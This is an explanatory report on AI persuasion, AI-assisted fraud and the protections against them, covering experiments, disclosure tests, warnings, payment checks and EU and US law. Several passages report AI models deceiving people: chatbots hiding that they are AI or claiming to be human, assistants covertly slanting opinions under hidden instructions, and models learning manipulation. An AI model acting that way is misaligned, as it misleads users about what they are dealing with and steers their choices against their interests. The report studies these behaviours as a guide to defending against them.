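The message's rarity only partly explains its small effect. Allowing for the people who never received it, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of about 0.09 points on those who did, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. A passing remark of some 50 words is probably a weak argument. Similar covert instructions could work when the topic was fixed. In a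 side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant secretly told to praise it, and their opinions moved about half as far as in the open conversation about basic income.

This is the best evidence so far that the exposure objection applies even to assistants people use every day. But it comes from a test of one restrained instruction in a system prompt. A company could also train its model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources.

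### Where people ask to be advised

The objection is much weaker outside politics. Political campaigns struggle to get people's attention, but someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy has raised the subject and wants an answer. The persuasive chatbot in the sponsored-book experiment had a large effect on such people. People who ask about their health or career are just as attentive, and most of those in the British trial of personal advice said they had followed it.

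Fraudsters have to contact people first, and most people ignore them. But a fraudster needs only a few victims, whereas a campaign has to win over a large share of the voters. A reply rate of 1.7% would be excellent for a scammer. One who spent $1 on each approach and took $5,000 from each victim would break even if about one in 85 of those who replied paid.

### Many people leaning the same way

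Human advisers have biases, but they don't all have the same ones. Imagine 1,000 advisers who each lean left or right at random on some question. In 95% of cases, between 469 and 531 of them will lean left, and their influence on the public will largely cancel out. If everyone consults one model instead, its bias pushes them all in the same direction. The push on each person may be very slight, and the company that made the model may not have intended it.

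If AI assistants all lean the same way, that does no harm when they are correct. Society is better off if every assistant tells parents that the measles vaccine is safe. The danger lies in questions that are open or that the model gets wrong, because people would no longer come across others who had reached a different answer. In Anthropic's trial, Claude Code nearly always favoured the same options when it had no assigned preferences. If 20 analysts consulted it and reached the same conclusion, a reader might mistake their agreement for 20 independent checks when it was closer to one.

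People may also push back less when an AI favors one view than when a person does. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI had no real opinion or had a fixed one, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change it.

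This may hold mainly for subjects that people don't care much about. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found the chatbot equally persuasive whether or not it said it was an AI. But many of the questions people ask an assistant are about subjects they care less about, such as the best time to exercise, and a model's leanings on those would attract little scrutiny.

### Control by a few companies

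A shared lean becomes more worrying when someone can choose it. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatment. Users could hardly miss it, but a company that wanted to influence an election would presumably be more careful.

Velez and colleagues think such a company would face a dilemma, because a subtle effort achieves little and a forceful one gets noticed. People rated even their restrained assistant about 0.12 points more biased than the ordinary version on a five-point scale, and were slightly less inclined to keep using it. A company might well accept these drawbacks, because the differences in what people said were small and they trusted the assistant as much as users of the ordinary version trusted theirs. They also used it about as often, though the researchers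 were paying them to use it.

A small effect could still matter in a close vote. If 40% of voters use the same assistant and it moves one in 100 of them from no to yes, the yes vote rises by 0.4 percentage points and the gap between the two sides changes by 0.8, enough to reverse a very close referendum. The effect would probably be smaller on a familiar issue or a famous candidate.

A company would have far more influence over people who directly ask its AI how to vote, but there seem to be few of them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who have such conversations can be larger than the share of conversations. At the 0.51% rate, someone who has 200 conversations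 will on average have one about elections or voting, although a few enthusiasts probably have most of these conversations.

Competition offers some protection, because users who dislike one assistant can switch to another. This protection is weaker if rival assistants share the same bias, or if the bias consists of leaving things out. Because the conversations are private, an opposing party also can't hear and answer an assistant's arguments the way it could answer a television advertisement.

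### Losses that fall on a few people

An average loss can be small even when some people are seriously harmed. If a million people lose an average of £10, everyone may have lost £10, or 100 people may have lost £100,000 each while the rest lost nothing. Fraud is closer to the second case. Experiments on persuasion usually report the average change in opinion, from which we can learn little about who changed most.

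Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, tried to find out which people AI persuades. In their Talk2AI project, they followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each person discussed the same subject every week: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated, among other things, the strength of their original arguments and how much the AI had changed their views.

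Participants' convictions barely changed. Those who started out very sure of their arguments mostly stayed that way, and few people moved from one end of the scale to the other. Participants did report some change of opinion, and the best predictor of it was how much they trusted AI. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or enjoyed thinking hard also reported more change.

The title of the paper claims too much. Talk2AI had no control group of people who discussed the subject with another person or didn't discuss it at all, so it can't show how much of any change the AI caused. It measured whether people felt influenced, and people who think well of AI or like to be agreeable may be more willing to say they felt influenced. The researchers interpret the answers more as a sense of having been influenced than as a lasting change of belief. About a third of the people they invited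 completed all four conversations, and those people may have liked AI more than most.

"Susceptible" is also a loaded word for some of these people, because it is reasonable for someone who enjoys thinking to change their mind after a good argument. That openness is a weakness only when the argument is bad or the speaker is dishonest. Costello and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments on conspiracy theories, where people who trusted AI moved further both towards the truth and away from it. In the eight-week experiment, people who trusted the assistant beforehand also seemed to move more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

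There is some evidence that trust in AI makes people easier to influence, but not enough to predict who will become a victim. Fraudsters don't need to predict this. The workers in the scam compounds dropped people who kept raising doubts, so those who remained were the most trusting, whatever their other traits. A persuader who can select targets this way can do a lot of damage even with a method that fails on nearly everyone.

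### Doubting honest messages

Fraud also harms people who never fall for it, because it makes honest messages less useful. Hinds and colleagues argue that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, not from the power of any single message. They also argue that such content could undermine trust in sources of information. A simple model shows how a small amount of dishonesty could have a large effect.

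Suppose a person gets messages that look alike, such as texts from a bank. A share q of them are dishonest. Acting on an honest message brings a gain of b, and acting on a dishonest one brings a loss of L. On average, trusting the messages pays as long as

(1 − q)b > qL

The left side is the chance that a message is honest times the gain, and the right side is the chance that it is dishonest times the loss. Rearranging gives q < b/(b + L). The table shows this limit on q for an honest message worth £10.

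| Loss from a dishonest message | Trust stops paying when the dishonest share reaches |
|---|---|
| £90 | 10% |
| £990 | 1% |
| £9,990 | 0.1% |

If trusting a dishonest message loses £990, then once one in 100 is dishonest, a sensible person should ignore all the messages, including the 99 genuine ones. A small increase in dishonest messages may be enough to reach that point. If five arrive alongside 990 honest ones, trusting them all is still worthwhile, but it no longer is if cheap AI lets fraudsters send ten.

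Suppose the dishonest share rises slightly further, to 1.1%. Out of 1,000 messages, 989 are honest and worth £9,890 in total, while the other 11 would cost people £10,890. If people ignore all 1,000, they save a net £1,000 but give up £9,890 of real benefits. This would look like a success in fraud statistics, because nobody was robbed. The fraudsters would not have to pay for the lost benefits, and neither the bank nor its customers could recover them.

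The model assumes that people can't tell honest messages from dishonest ones. If they can check a message for £2 worth of effort, for example by ringing the number on their bank card, checking makes more sense than trusting once more than about 0.2% of messages are dishonest. If 1.1% are dishonest, the average message is still worth £7.89 after the cost of checking. Distrust does the most damage where checking is slow or impossible, as when a stranger asks for help or an unfamiliar charity asks for money.

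It also assumes that people know how many messages are dishonest. They may overestimate the number and give up on honest senders too early, or underestimate it and keep losing money. There is some evidence that people underestimate it. The people whom GPT-4o misled about conspiracy theories didn't trust AI less afterwards, and eight weeks with a biased assistant didn't measurably lower people's trust in it. The danger is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that AI has made any important kind of message dishonest so often that people would be better off not trusting it.

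### Friends, services and gullibility

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks people will trust AI for the wrong reasons. In *AI and Trust* (2023), he distinguishes between interpersonal trust and social trust. We trust a friend because we know their character, which is interpersonal trust. Social trust lets us depend on strangers, such as a taxi company, because laws and technology make their behaviour predictable. People already confuse the two when they think of companies as friends, and Schneier expects AI to make the confusion much worse. An assistant talks like a person and may have a lot of information about its user's life, so people will treat it as a friend even though it is a service. The company that controls it can then take advantage of them.

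Surveys of chatbot users support part of this. Some users consider their AI a friend, and many trust chatbots more than the companies that build them. But thinking of an AI as a friend may not make people depend on it much more. In AISI's month-long trial, friendliness did far more to make a model seem like a friend than to make people rely on it. Schneier's argument seems strongest for people who confide in an AI companion for years, and no experiment has followed people for that long.

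The psychologist Hugo Mercier is more optimistic. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and keep track of who has been reliable. He calls this "open vigilance" and thinks it had to evolve, because people would have stopped listening to others if listening had done them more harm than good. He also points out that propaganda and political campaigns usually change far fewer minds than their makers hope.

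This account fits well with the voters who ignored campaign chatbots and the Italians who kept their convictions. It fits less well with the people who failed to notice false claims in a fast conversation, or with the participants in Tomaino's experiments who didn't bother to argue back. Vigilance also depends on having information to judge by, and people who learned from other people to take attention as a sign of good will may need time to unlearn that with machines.

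They will probably unlearn it, as most people learned to delete emails from supposed foreign princes. Mercier's listeners stop listening when it no longer benefits them, just as the model of the bank's messages predicts. But if people learn to hang up on every unexpected call, their bank will find it much harder to reach them when it really has spotted a theft, even though they will also be much harder to rob.

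## Do disclosure, labels and other protections work?

A good protection would stop a fraudster's call without stopping the bank's. Many proposals begin with AI disclosure, which means telling people that they are talking to an AI. Disclosure protects people only if they find out and it changes what they believe or do.

### Will a chatbot admit to being an AI?

In *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at AISI surveyed 503 British adults and found that 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. They then asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about whether the other party was an AI. Some people would have asked whether the stranger was married, or suggested a video call. People were less likely to ask outright in dating scenarios, probably because a real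 match might take offence.

Seventeen text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent, were asked directly whether they were AI. The share of replies that clearly disclosed this ranged from 8% to 92% depending on the model, with 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86% for its newer GPT-5.1. Six models that speak aloud scored between 10% and 57%. Evasive answers counted as failures, so the remaining replies weren't necessarily lies. The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. Models also disclosed less often in scam and dating scenarios than in customer service, although their instructions didn't mention disclosure.

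An operator can override this honesty. With no role to play, Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being an AI close to 90% of the time. When the researchers added one sentence to its system prompt telling it to hide that it was an AI, the rate fell below 5%. They gave the same instruction to the models that had scored best, and none stayed above 27%.

In another test, Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* found that all eight leading models tested hid that they were AIs when operators told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without such an instruction when the task rewarded it. A business could therefore deceive its customers this way without anyone there deciding to.

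### Does knowing it is an AI help?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The bot behaved the same way with everyone, and only the on-screen notice differed. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. The third group saw the label and also read the bot's instructions, including which side it would argue for, how, and that it was supposed to hide this aim.

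| What people saw | Average shift towards the bot's side, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no difference, although 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. At least 98% of every group, including the one with no notice, already knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added no new information. The experiment can't show how a label affects someone who believes they are talking to a person.

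Some evidence suggests that disclosing AI authorship wouldn't do much, at least in politics. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, a chatbot that posed as a person was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found the same for written policy messages, even though 94.6% of the people who saw a label naming the author as an AI or a human believed it. Some older experiments seem to show the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, though people can judge an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion.

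Fraud may be different, because a romance-baiting scam depends on the victim believing that the friend is real. A victim who learned that the friend was a chatbot would probably stop sending money, whatever they thought of its arguments. But the fraudster running the chatbot won't label it.

### Warning people about the chatbot's aim

Reading the bot's instructions halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. People who had read them silently argued back more and thought worse of the campaign, but they didn't end the conversation sooner. The researchers can't tell which part of the notice reduced the effect, though the part about hiding the aim may have been especially off-putting. People might also stop reading such notices if they saw them often.

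Unlike this kind of notice, a general warning doesn't depend on the operator being honest about its aims. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a conversation that operators can instruct chatbots to persuade people and that the answers may be one-sided. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political views by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no clear difference. A school or a phone company could give the general warning without knowing anything about the operator.

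The warning didn't measurably lower people's trust in AI overall, which is encouraging. But Orchinik and Rand tested it only on political questions where both sides have reasonable arguments. They didn't test whether the warning would make people resist an AI that was correctly talking them out of a conspiracy theory.

Warnings about flattery have had less effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that took their side. A plain AI label again had no detectable effect. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust in it, but people were still about as sure they had been right and no more willing to make amends.

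The title overstates this. The banners lowered ratings of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically differ) and lowered people's certainty that they had been right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the fall in trust was statistically clear, but the two effects were close in size. A small benefit is still possible, though there was no sign of one in people's willingness to make amends.

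Disclosure has also done little to protect people making financial decisions. "Sponsored" labels barely reduced sales in the book experiment, and people choosing an index fund followed the chatbot's advice just as often when they knew that a bank with an interest in their choice was behind it. This may be because a warning helps only people who have other information or opinions to weigh against the advice. Most adults have heard arguments on both sides of a political issue, but someone comparing two fee structures may have no view of their own. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person isn't there to give their side.

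### Labels on pictures, recordings and text

Some protections label content. The label may be based on provenance data (a record of a file's origin and edits) or on software that guesses whether an AI made the file. A label is useful against fraud only if it makes people doubt fakes without making them doubt genuine content too.

Provenance records can lead people to distrust honest content. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a review by the US standards agency, describes research in which provenance information lowered trust in manipulated media. But when a label marked the record as falsified or incomplete, people trusted the content less than if they had seen no record, even when the content was honest. People could therefore distrust a news photographer's genuine photo of a flood if an app lost part of its record.

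Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* describes how attackers could deliberately make authentic media look synthetic or fakes look real. It also acknowledges that some platforms strip out provenance records. Ashraf predicts that fraudsters will increasingly tamper with these signals as more organisations rely on them.

According to NIST, several studies found that software for detecting AI-written text did little better than chance on short texts, and most scam messages are short. Detectors also wrongly flagged English text as AI-written more often when the writer wasn't a native speaker. These findings date from 2024, and both the detectors and the AI models have changed since.

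Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would only partly help people decide whom to trust, because an honest bank may use a synthetic voice and a scammer can send a real photograph of somebody else.

### Teaching people about AI

People who understand AI better might need fewer labels. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans discussed little-known political topics and a city budget with a chatbot that was either neutral or had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. The slanted versions swayed both Democrats and Republicans, often against their party's usual position.

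People who said they knew more about AI than the general population seemed to be swayed less, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was statistically clear in only one comparison, among Democrats discussing topics that conservatives tend to support. People who rated their knowledge highly may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI. About 54% of those with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, but they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Fisher suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that knowing AI makes mistakes might protect people.

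A randomised trial gives better evidence that knowledge itself helps. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a game as a language model in training. They guessed the next word, imitated model answers and picked the replies that would earn a reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then interacted with an AI that asked for a charity donation, demanded money for no particular reason or recommended hotels.

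Players had 42% lower odds of doing what the AI wanted, which means the share who did it fell by less than 42%. If half the control group had given in, for example, about 37% of players would have. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the game may have made people harder to persuade in general and not just better at spotting bad requests. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than the control group did and less to the AI that demanded money. That hints at better judgement, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay.

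### Practising with scams

Training aimed at fraud has stronger evidence behind it. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 27,162 people in Uganda who used their phones to send and store money. Participants could ring a free number and hear a story about a couple running a small business. When a caller asked the couple for a PIN or promised a prize, listeners pressed a key to choose what to do and then heard what happened. The story taught listeners to pause, check through a trusted channel, and then refuse or report.

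Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. They also saved more through their phones and said the service felt safer, so the training hadn't scared them away from honest transactions. Text messages warning of fraud didn't protect people who hadn't had the training, but they led trained users to file more complaints with the regulator. This suggests that reminders mainly help people who have already practised what to do.

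The stories in Uganda involved quick tricks, but scams that rely on weeks of false friendship are harder to practise for. *Love, Lies and Learning in Online Dating* (Tattan-Birch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested a game about romance scams on 4,201 UK adults, who then answered messages in a simulated dating app. The table shows how often they responded correctly to scam messages.

| | Game | Written advice | Control |
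|---|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 85% | 76% | 60% |
| Four weeks later | 75% | 71% | 70% |

The players' lead over the control group shrank from 25 percentage points to 5, partly because the control group improved, perhaps from practice in the first test. The game also made people friendlier to honest matches. Right after playing, 51% of players' replies to legitimate messages were encouraging, compared with 37% in the control group. But the messages were simulated, and the participants had no romantic attachment to the senders.

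### Safeguards inside the model

Developers can train a model to keep to accurate claims or to refuse to deceive people. This would protect users who never read a warning, but only if the operator can't switch the protection off or easily get a model without it.

Neither condition currently holds. Accuracy instructions and limits on length and speed worked in the persuasion experiments, but an operator can remove them. If a model refuses, the operator can also switch to a competing model that doesn't, or to an open model.

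Refusals also work only when the model detects that something is wrong. A request to text a stranger warmly for a week may look harmless. Safety filters missed the romance-baiting chats for the same reason.

Still, developers could do more to ensure that their models disclose that they are AIs. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in AISI's test suggests that training makes a big difference to whether a model does so. Wynne points out that companies already accept, in their own specifications and usage policies, that people should know when they are talking to an AI. A developer could make disclosure a rule that no operator can override. Fraudsters would move to other models, but most shops would probably use the model as supplied.

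### Checks outside the conversation

Warnings and training work only if people get suspicious at the right moment. Ashraf argues that defences against fraud should protect the decision to pay rather than rely on people to spot fakes. He recommends pausing and then confirming the request through a separate channel.

Such a check can work even when the person being deceived suspects nothing. If the company in Hong Kong had required staff to confirm every large transfer by calling a number from its own directory, the finance employee could have believed that everyone on the video call was real and still saved HK$200 million by following the rule. The rule would also have to apply to requests from the real chief financial officer, so that nobody could take the confirmation call as an insult.

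A family password works similarly. A fraudster can clone a grandchild's voice without knowing the word the family agreed on, so the grandparent doesn't have to notice anything odd about the voice. But the grandparent does have to remember to ask for the password while the caller is begging for help.

A payment delay requires even less of the victim. While the bank holds the money, the victim's daughter may ask about it or another victim may report the receiving account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day brings a one in ten chance that something like this exposes the fraud. A three-day hold would then stop 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of fraudulent payments. If the average fraud is £5,000, the hold saves an average of about £1,355 per fraudulent payment held.

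Delaying payments makes honest customers wait. If one in 1,000 delayed payments is fraudulent, the delay saves only about £1.36 for each honest payment, and many people would pay more than that to avoid a three-day wait. If one in 20 is fraudulent, it saves about £71. A bank therefore has good reason to delay only payments that look suspicious, such as a large first transfer to an account that has just received money from a dozen strangers, a pattern the bank can see but the victim can't.

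Bank warnings are weaker than delays because they have to persuade the victim, who may trust the fraudster more than the bank. A fraudster can also tell the victim in advance to expect a warning and ignore it. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults?* reports that people who work with older victims see little benefit in generic warnings. They prefer transaction alerts and call blocking, which leave less for the person to judge.

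Support for these checks comes more from reasoning and experience than from measured results. Ashraf offers his as a proposal to test, and the practitioners gave their opinions. The trial in Uganda is the best support for call-back checks because the routine included checking through a trusted channel, but it doesn't show how much that step contributed.

Ashraf expects fraudsters to adapt by answering call-backs with cloned voices, so the number called has to come from a source they don't control. A call-back doesn't stop romance-baiting, because the victim's new friend is the fraudster and would answer the call. A short delay may not help much either when the victim pays in instalments over several weeks. If the victim first buys cryptocurrency from a lawful exchange, the bank sees only a payment to the exchange.

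### Fraudsters and lawful businesses

A fraud usually has to end in a payment or a stolen login, so it can still fail at that step even if the victim has been persuaded. The man with the budgeting app might have kept his savings if his bank had held the unusual transfer overnight. An AI label wouldn't have helped him, because he already knew he was talking to a chatbot.

Payment checks are almost useless against a lawful business with a conflict of interest, because a customer who orders a coffee machine is paying a real shop, a call-back reaches that shop, and the machine arrives. Giving customers a few days to change their minds might not undo many sales either. In the book experiment, most people who had kept their book still wanted it after they learned how the chatbot had sold it to them.

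But a lawful business has a name, a reputation and a contract with the company that supplies its model. If the supplier trained the model not to disparage rival products when an operator tells it to, customers would benefit without having to notice anything. An auditor could also compare a shop's claims about its chatbot with the system prompt. Where a question has a right answer, as with the two index funds, a calculator from someone with nothing to sell would probably help more than another notice about who is paying.

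Practice and general warnings could help against both, since they don't need the persuader's cooperation. Honest disclosure does, and a campaign or shop that told the truth about its chatbot's aims could lose voters or customers to a rival that said nothing. In the political experiment, disclosure halved the bot's effect and made people think worse of the campaign.

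## Which rules apply already, and is there a case for more?

A law could remove this disadvantage by making every shop and campaign disclose the same things. It could also ban some methods of persuasion, or make someone other than the victim cover the losses from a fraud. The European Union's AI Act bans some methods of persuasion and requires some disclosures. The United States relies mostly on consumer law that is much older than chatbots. One of the UK's strongest protections against scams is a rule for banks that applies whether or not the scammer used AI.

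### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices, including harmful manipulation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities can fine a company that breaks them up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation originally covered only "subliminal" techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the final text into four conditions, and a practice is banned only if it meets all four.

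The first condition is that someone supplies or uses an AI system, which covers both the company that puts a chatbot on the market and the operator that deploys it.

For the ban to apply, the system must also use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The ban can apply even if no human intended any of this. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on how a model can learn manipulation from its training data. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the supplier took suitable precautions.

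The technique must also seriously reduce someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. If the manipulation was tailored to one person, they can consider its effect on that person instead.

Finally, the choice must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Under the Commission's guidelines, regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

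### A scam and a sales pitch

The table applies these conditions to two of the invented chatbots from earlier. The fraudster's chatbot befriends a lonely widower. The shop's chatbot says only true things about a sponsored coffee machine but makes the other machines sound dull.

| Condition | Fraudster's chatbot | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
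| It uses a banned technique | Yes, a false identity and a fake investment | Arguable |
| It distorts an informed decision | Yes | Possibly |
| Significant harm is likely | Yes, he may lose his savings | No |

The ban on manipulation clearly covers the fraudster's chatbot. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and one that imitates a friend's or relative's voice to run a scam. Harm only has to be likely, so a regulator could in theory act while the false friendship was still forming. A related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under the guidelines, loneliness doesn't count as one of these, but exploiting it can still fall under the ban on manipulation.

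The ban is unlikely to deter fraudsters, who are already committing a crime, and matters more to the companies that supply the models. The European Commission expects suppliers to build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable misuse, to prohibit such misuse in their contracts, and to act if they learn that a customer is breaking the rules. It doesn't expect them to monitor everything their customers do, which limits how much misuse they will notice.

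The shopping assistant is harder to judge on the earlier conditions. Under the guidelines, advertising is not manipulative in itself, but they also cite a ruling by the EU's top court that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A regulator might therefore object to the dull descriptions of rival machines. But the case does not meet the last condition, because ending up with a slightly worse coffee machine is not a significant harm.

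Selling it to a million people probably wouldn't change that. The number of people affected counts, but the Commission also says that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. The ban would probably not apply to a shop that steered a million customers into overpaying by €5 each, even though they would lose €5 million in total. Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower standard of harm for their experiments at Google DeepMind partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

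The ban could still apply to a lawful business when the possible loss is larger. In the earlier example of two invented index-fund providers, choosing the worse one cost only about $2 on a $100 deposit. With the same fees in euros, that choice would cost about €2,996 on a €50,000 deposit, before any gains or losses. If a bank's chatbot used deception to steer retired people to the worse provider, a regulator could reasonably call that loss significant.

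The ban fits political persuasion poorly. The guidelines mainly describe physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, though these may combine with wider harm to society. A chatbot that shifts a voter's opinion by a few points on a scale has not obviously caused any of these harms.

Under the guidelines, the ban could cover a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, but not one that is merely designed to seem human and keep people engaged. Keeping someone for an extra minute by promising to tell them one more thing would almost certainly be legal under this rule.

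The Commission even allows some hidden influence if it is good for people. In one example, a therapeutic chatbot may legally use subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. El-Sayed and colleagues would say the chatbot still harmed the smokers' ability to decide for themselves.

EU consumer law fills part of the gap. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator has to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, not that it causes significant harm. The shopping assistant is therefore more likely to be found in breach of the 2005 directive than of the AI Act. But the directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers, so it doesn't apply to political campaigns.

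### The duty to disclose AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed several other parts of the Act, gave companies whose systems were already on the market four more months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. That extension ended on 2 December. It never applied to the duty to disclose a chatbot, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

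The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), also non-binding, set a fairly high standard for telling people they are dealing with an AI. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning it in the terms and conditions is not enough. One clear notice at the start will usually do, but companies will probably need to repeat it where people may be misled or form attachments, as with financial advice and AI companions. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

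The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads it narrowly. The exception covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, for example, but not a chatbot open to the general public, because children and people who know little about AI might use it.

These rules should make it harder for a lawful business to pass off its chatbot as a person. In AISI's tests, one sentence in the system prompt made most models hide that they were AIs. A shop that wrote such a sentence for customers in the EU would now be breaking the law. The duty falls on whoever provides the finished chatbot, often the shop itself, while the guidelines only encourage the developer of the underlying model to build disclosure into it.

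Article 50 also leaves out people who have AI write a message and then send it themselves. This exception makes sense for a customer service worker who wants help with a difficult reply. It also covers the practice that insiders from the scam compounds described, in which a person pastes ChatGPT's text into the chat.

AI agents that make bookings or negotiate with people have an additional duty to disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. This is closer to what people need to know when deciding whom to trust, though an agent that names its employer may still not disclose how the employer wants it to influence them.

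The 2026 regulation puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the Act for most chatbots, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities generally supervise a shop that builds its own chatbot on somebody else's model.

### The United States

The main federal protection is a section of the Federal Trade Commission Act that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, even by omission, about something that matters to their choice. A chatbot that promoted a sponsored product while claiming to be neutral would probably be deceptive under this test, even if everything it said about the product were true.

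Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The shop that takes €5 from each of a million customers would therefore face more legal risk under American law than under Article 5.

The FTC's power to punish is weaker, because it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. Partly because of this, it adopted a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, which has applied since April 2024 and allows it to seek penalties and refunds. The rule covers a caller who pretends to be from the victim's bank. As adopted, it doesn't cover a caller who clones a grandchild's voice, and in February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. A romance-baiting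 scammer who poses as an invented friend isn't impersonating a real person, but taking the victim's money is still fraud.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they test for harm and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

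A year later the FTC began to look at AI companies more broadly. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, the day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The investigation concerns safety incidents and harm to consumers in general, and there is no public sign that it focuses on persuasion.

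The FTC is also interested in slanted answers. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that on 1 July the agency asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions. Treating political bias as deception could expose a company that secretly tilted its assistant. It would also give an agency run by political appointees a say in which answers count as neutral.

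California has gone further on companion chatbots with SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and they need a procedure for dealing with users who talk about suicide. If they know that a user is a child, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

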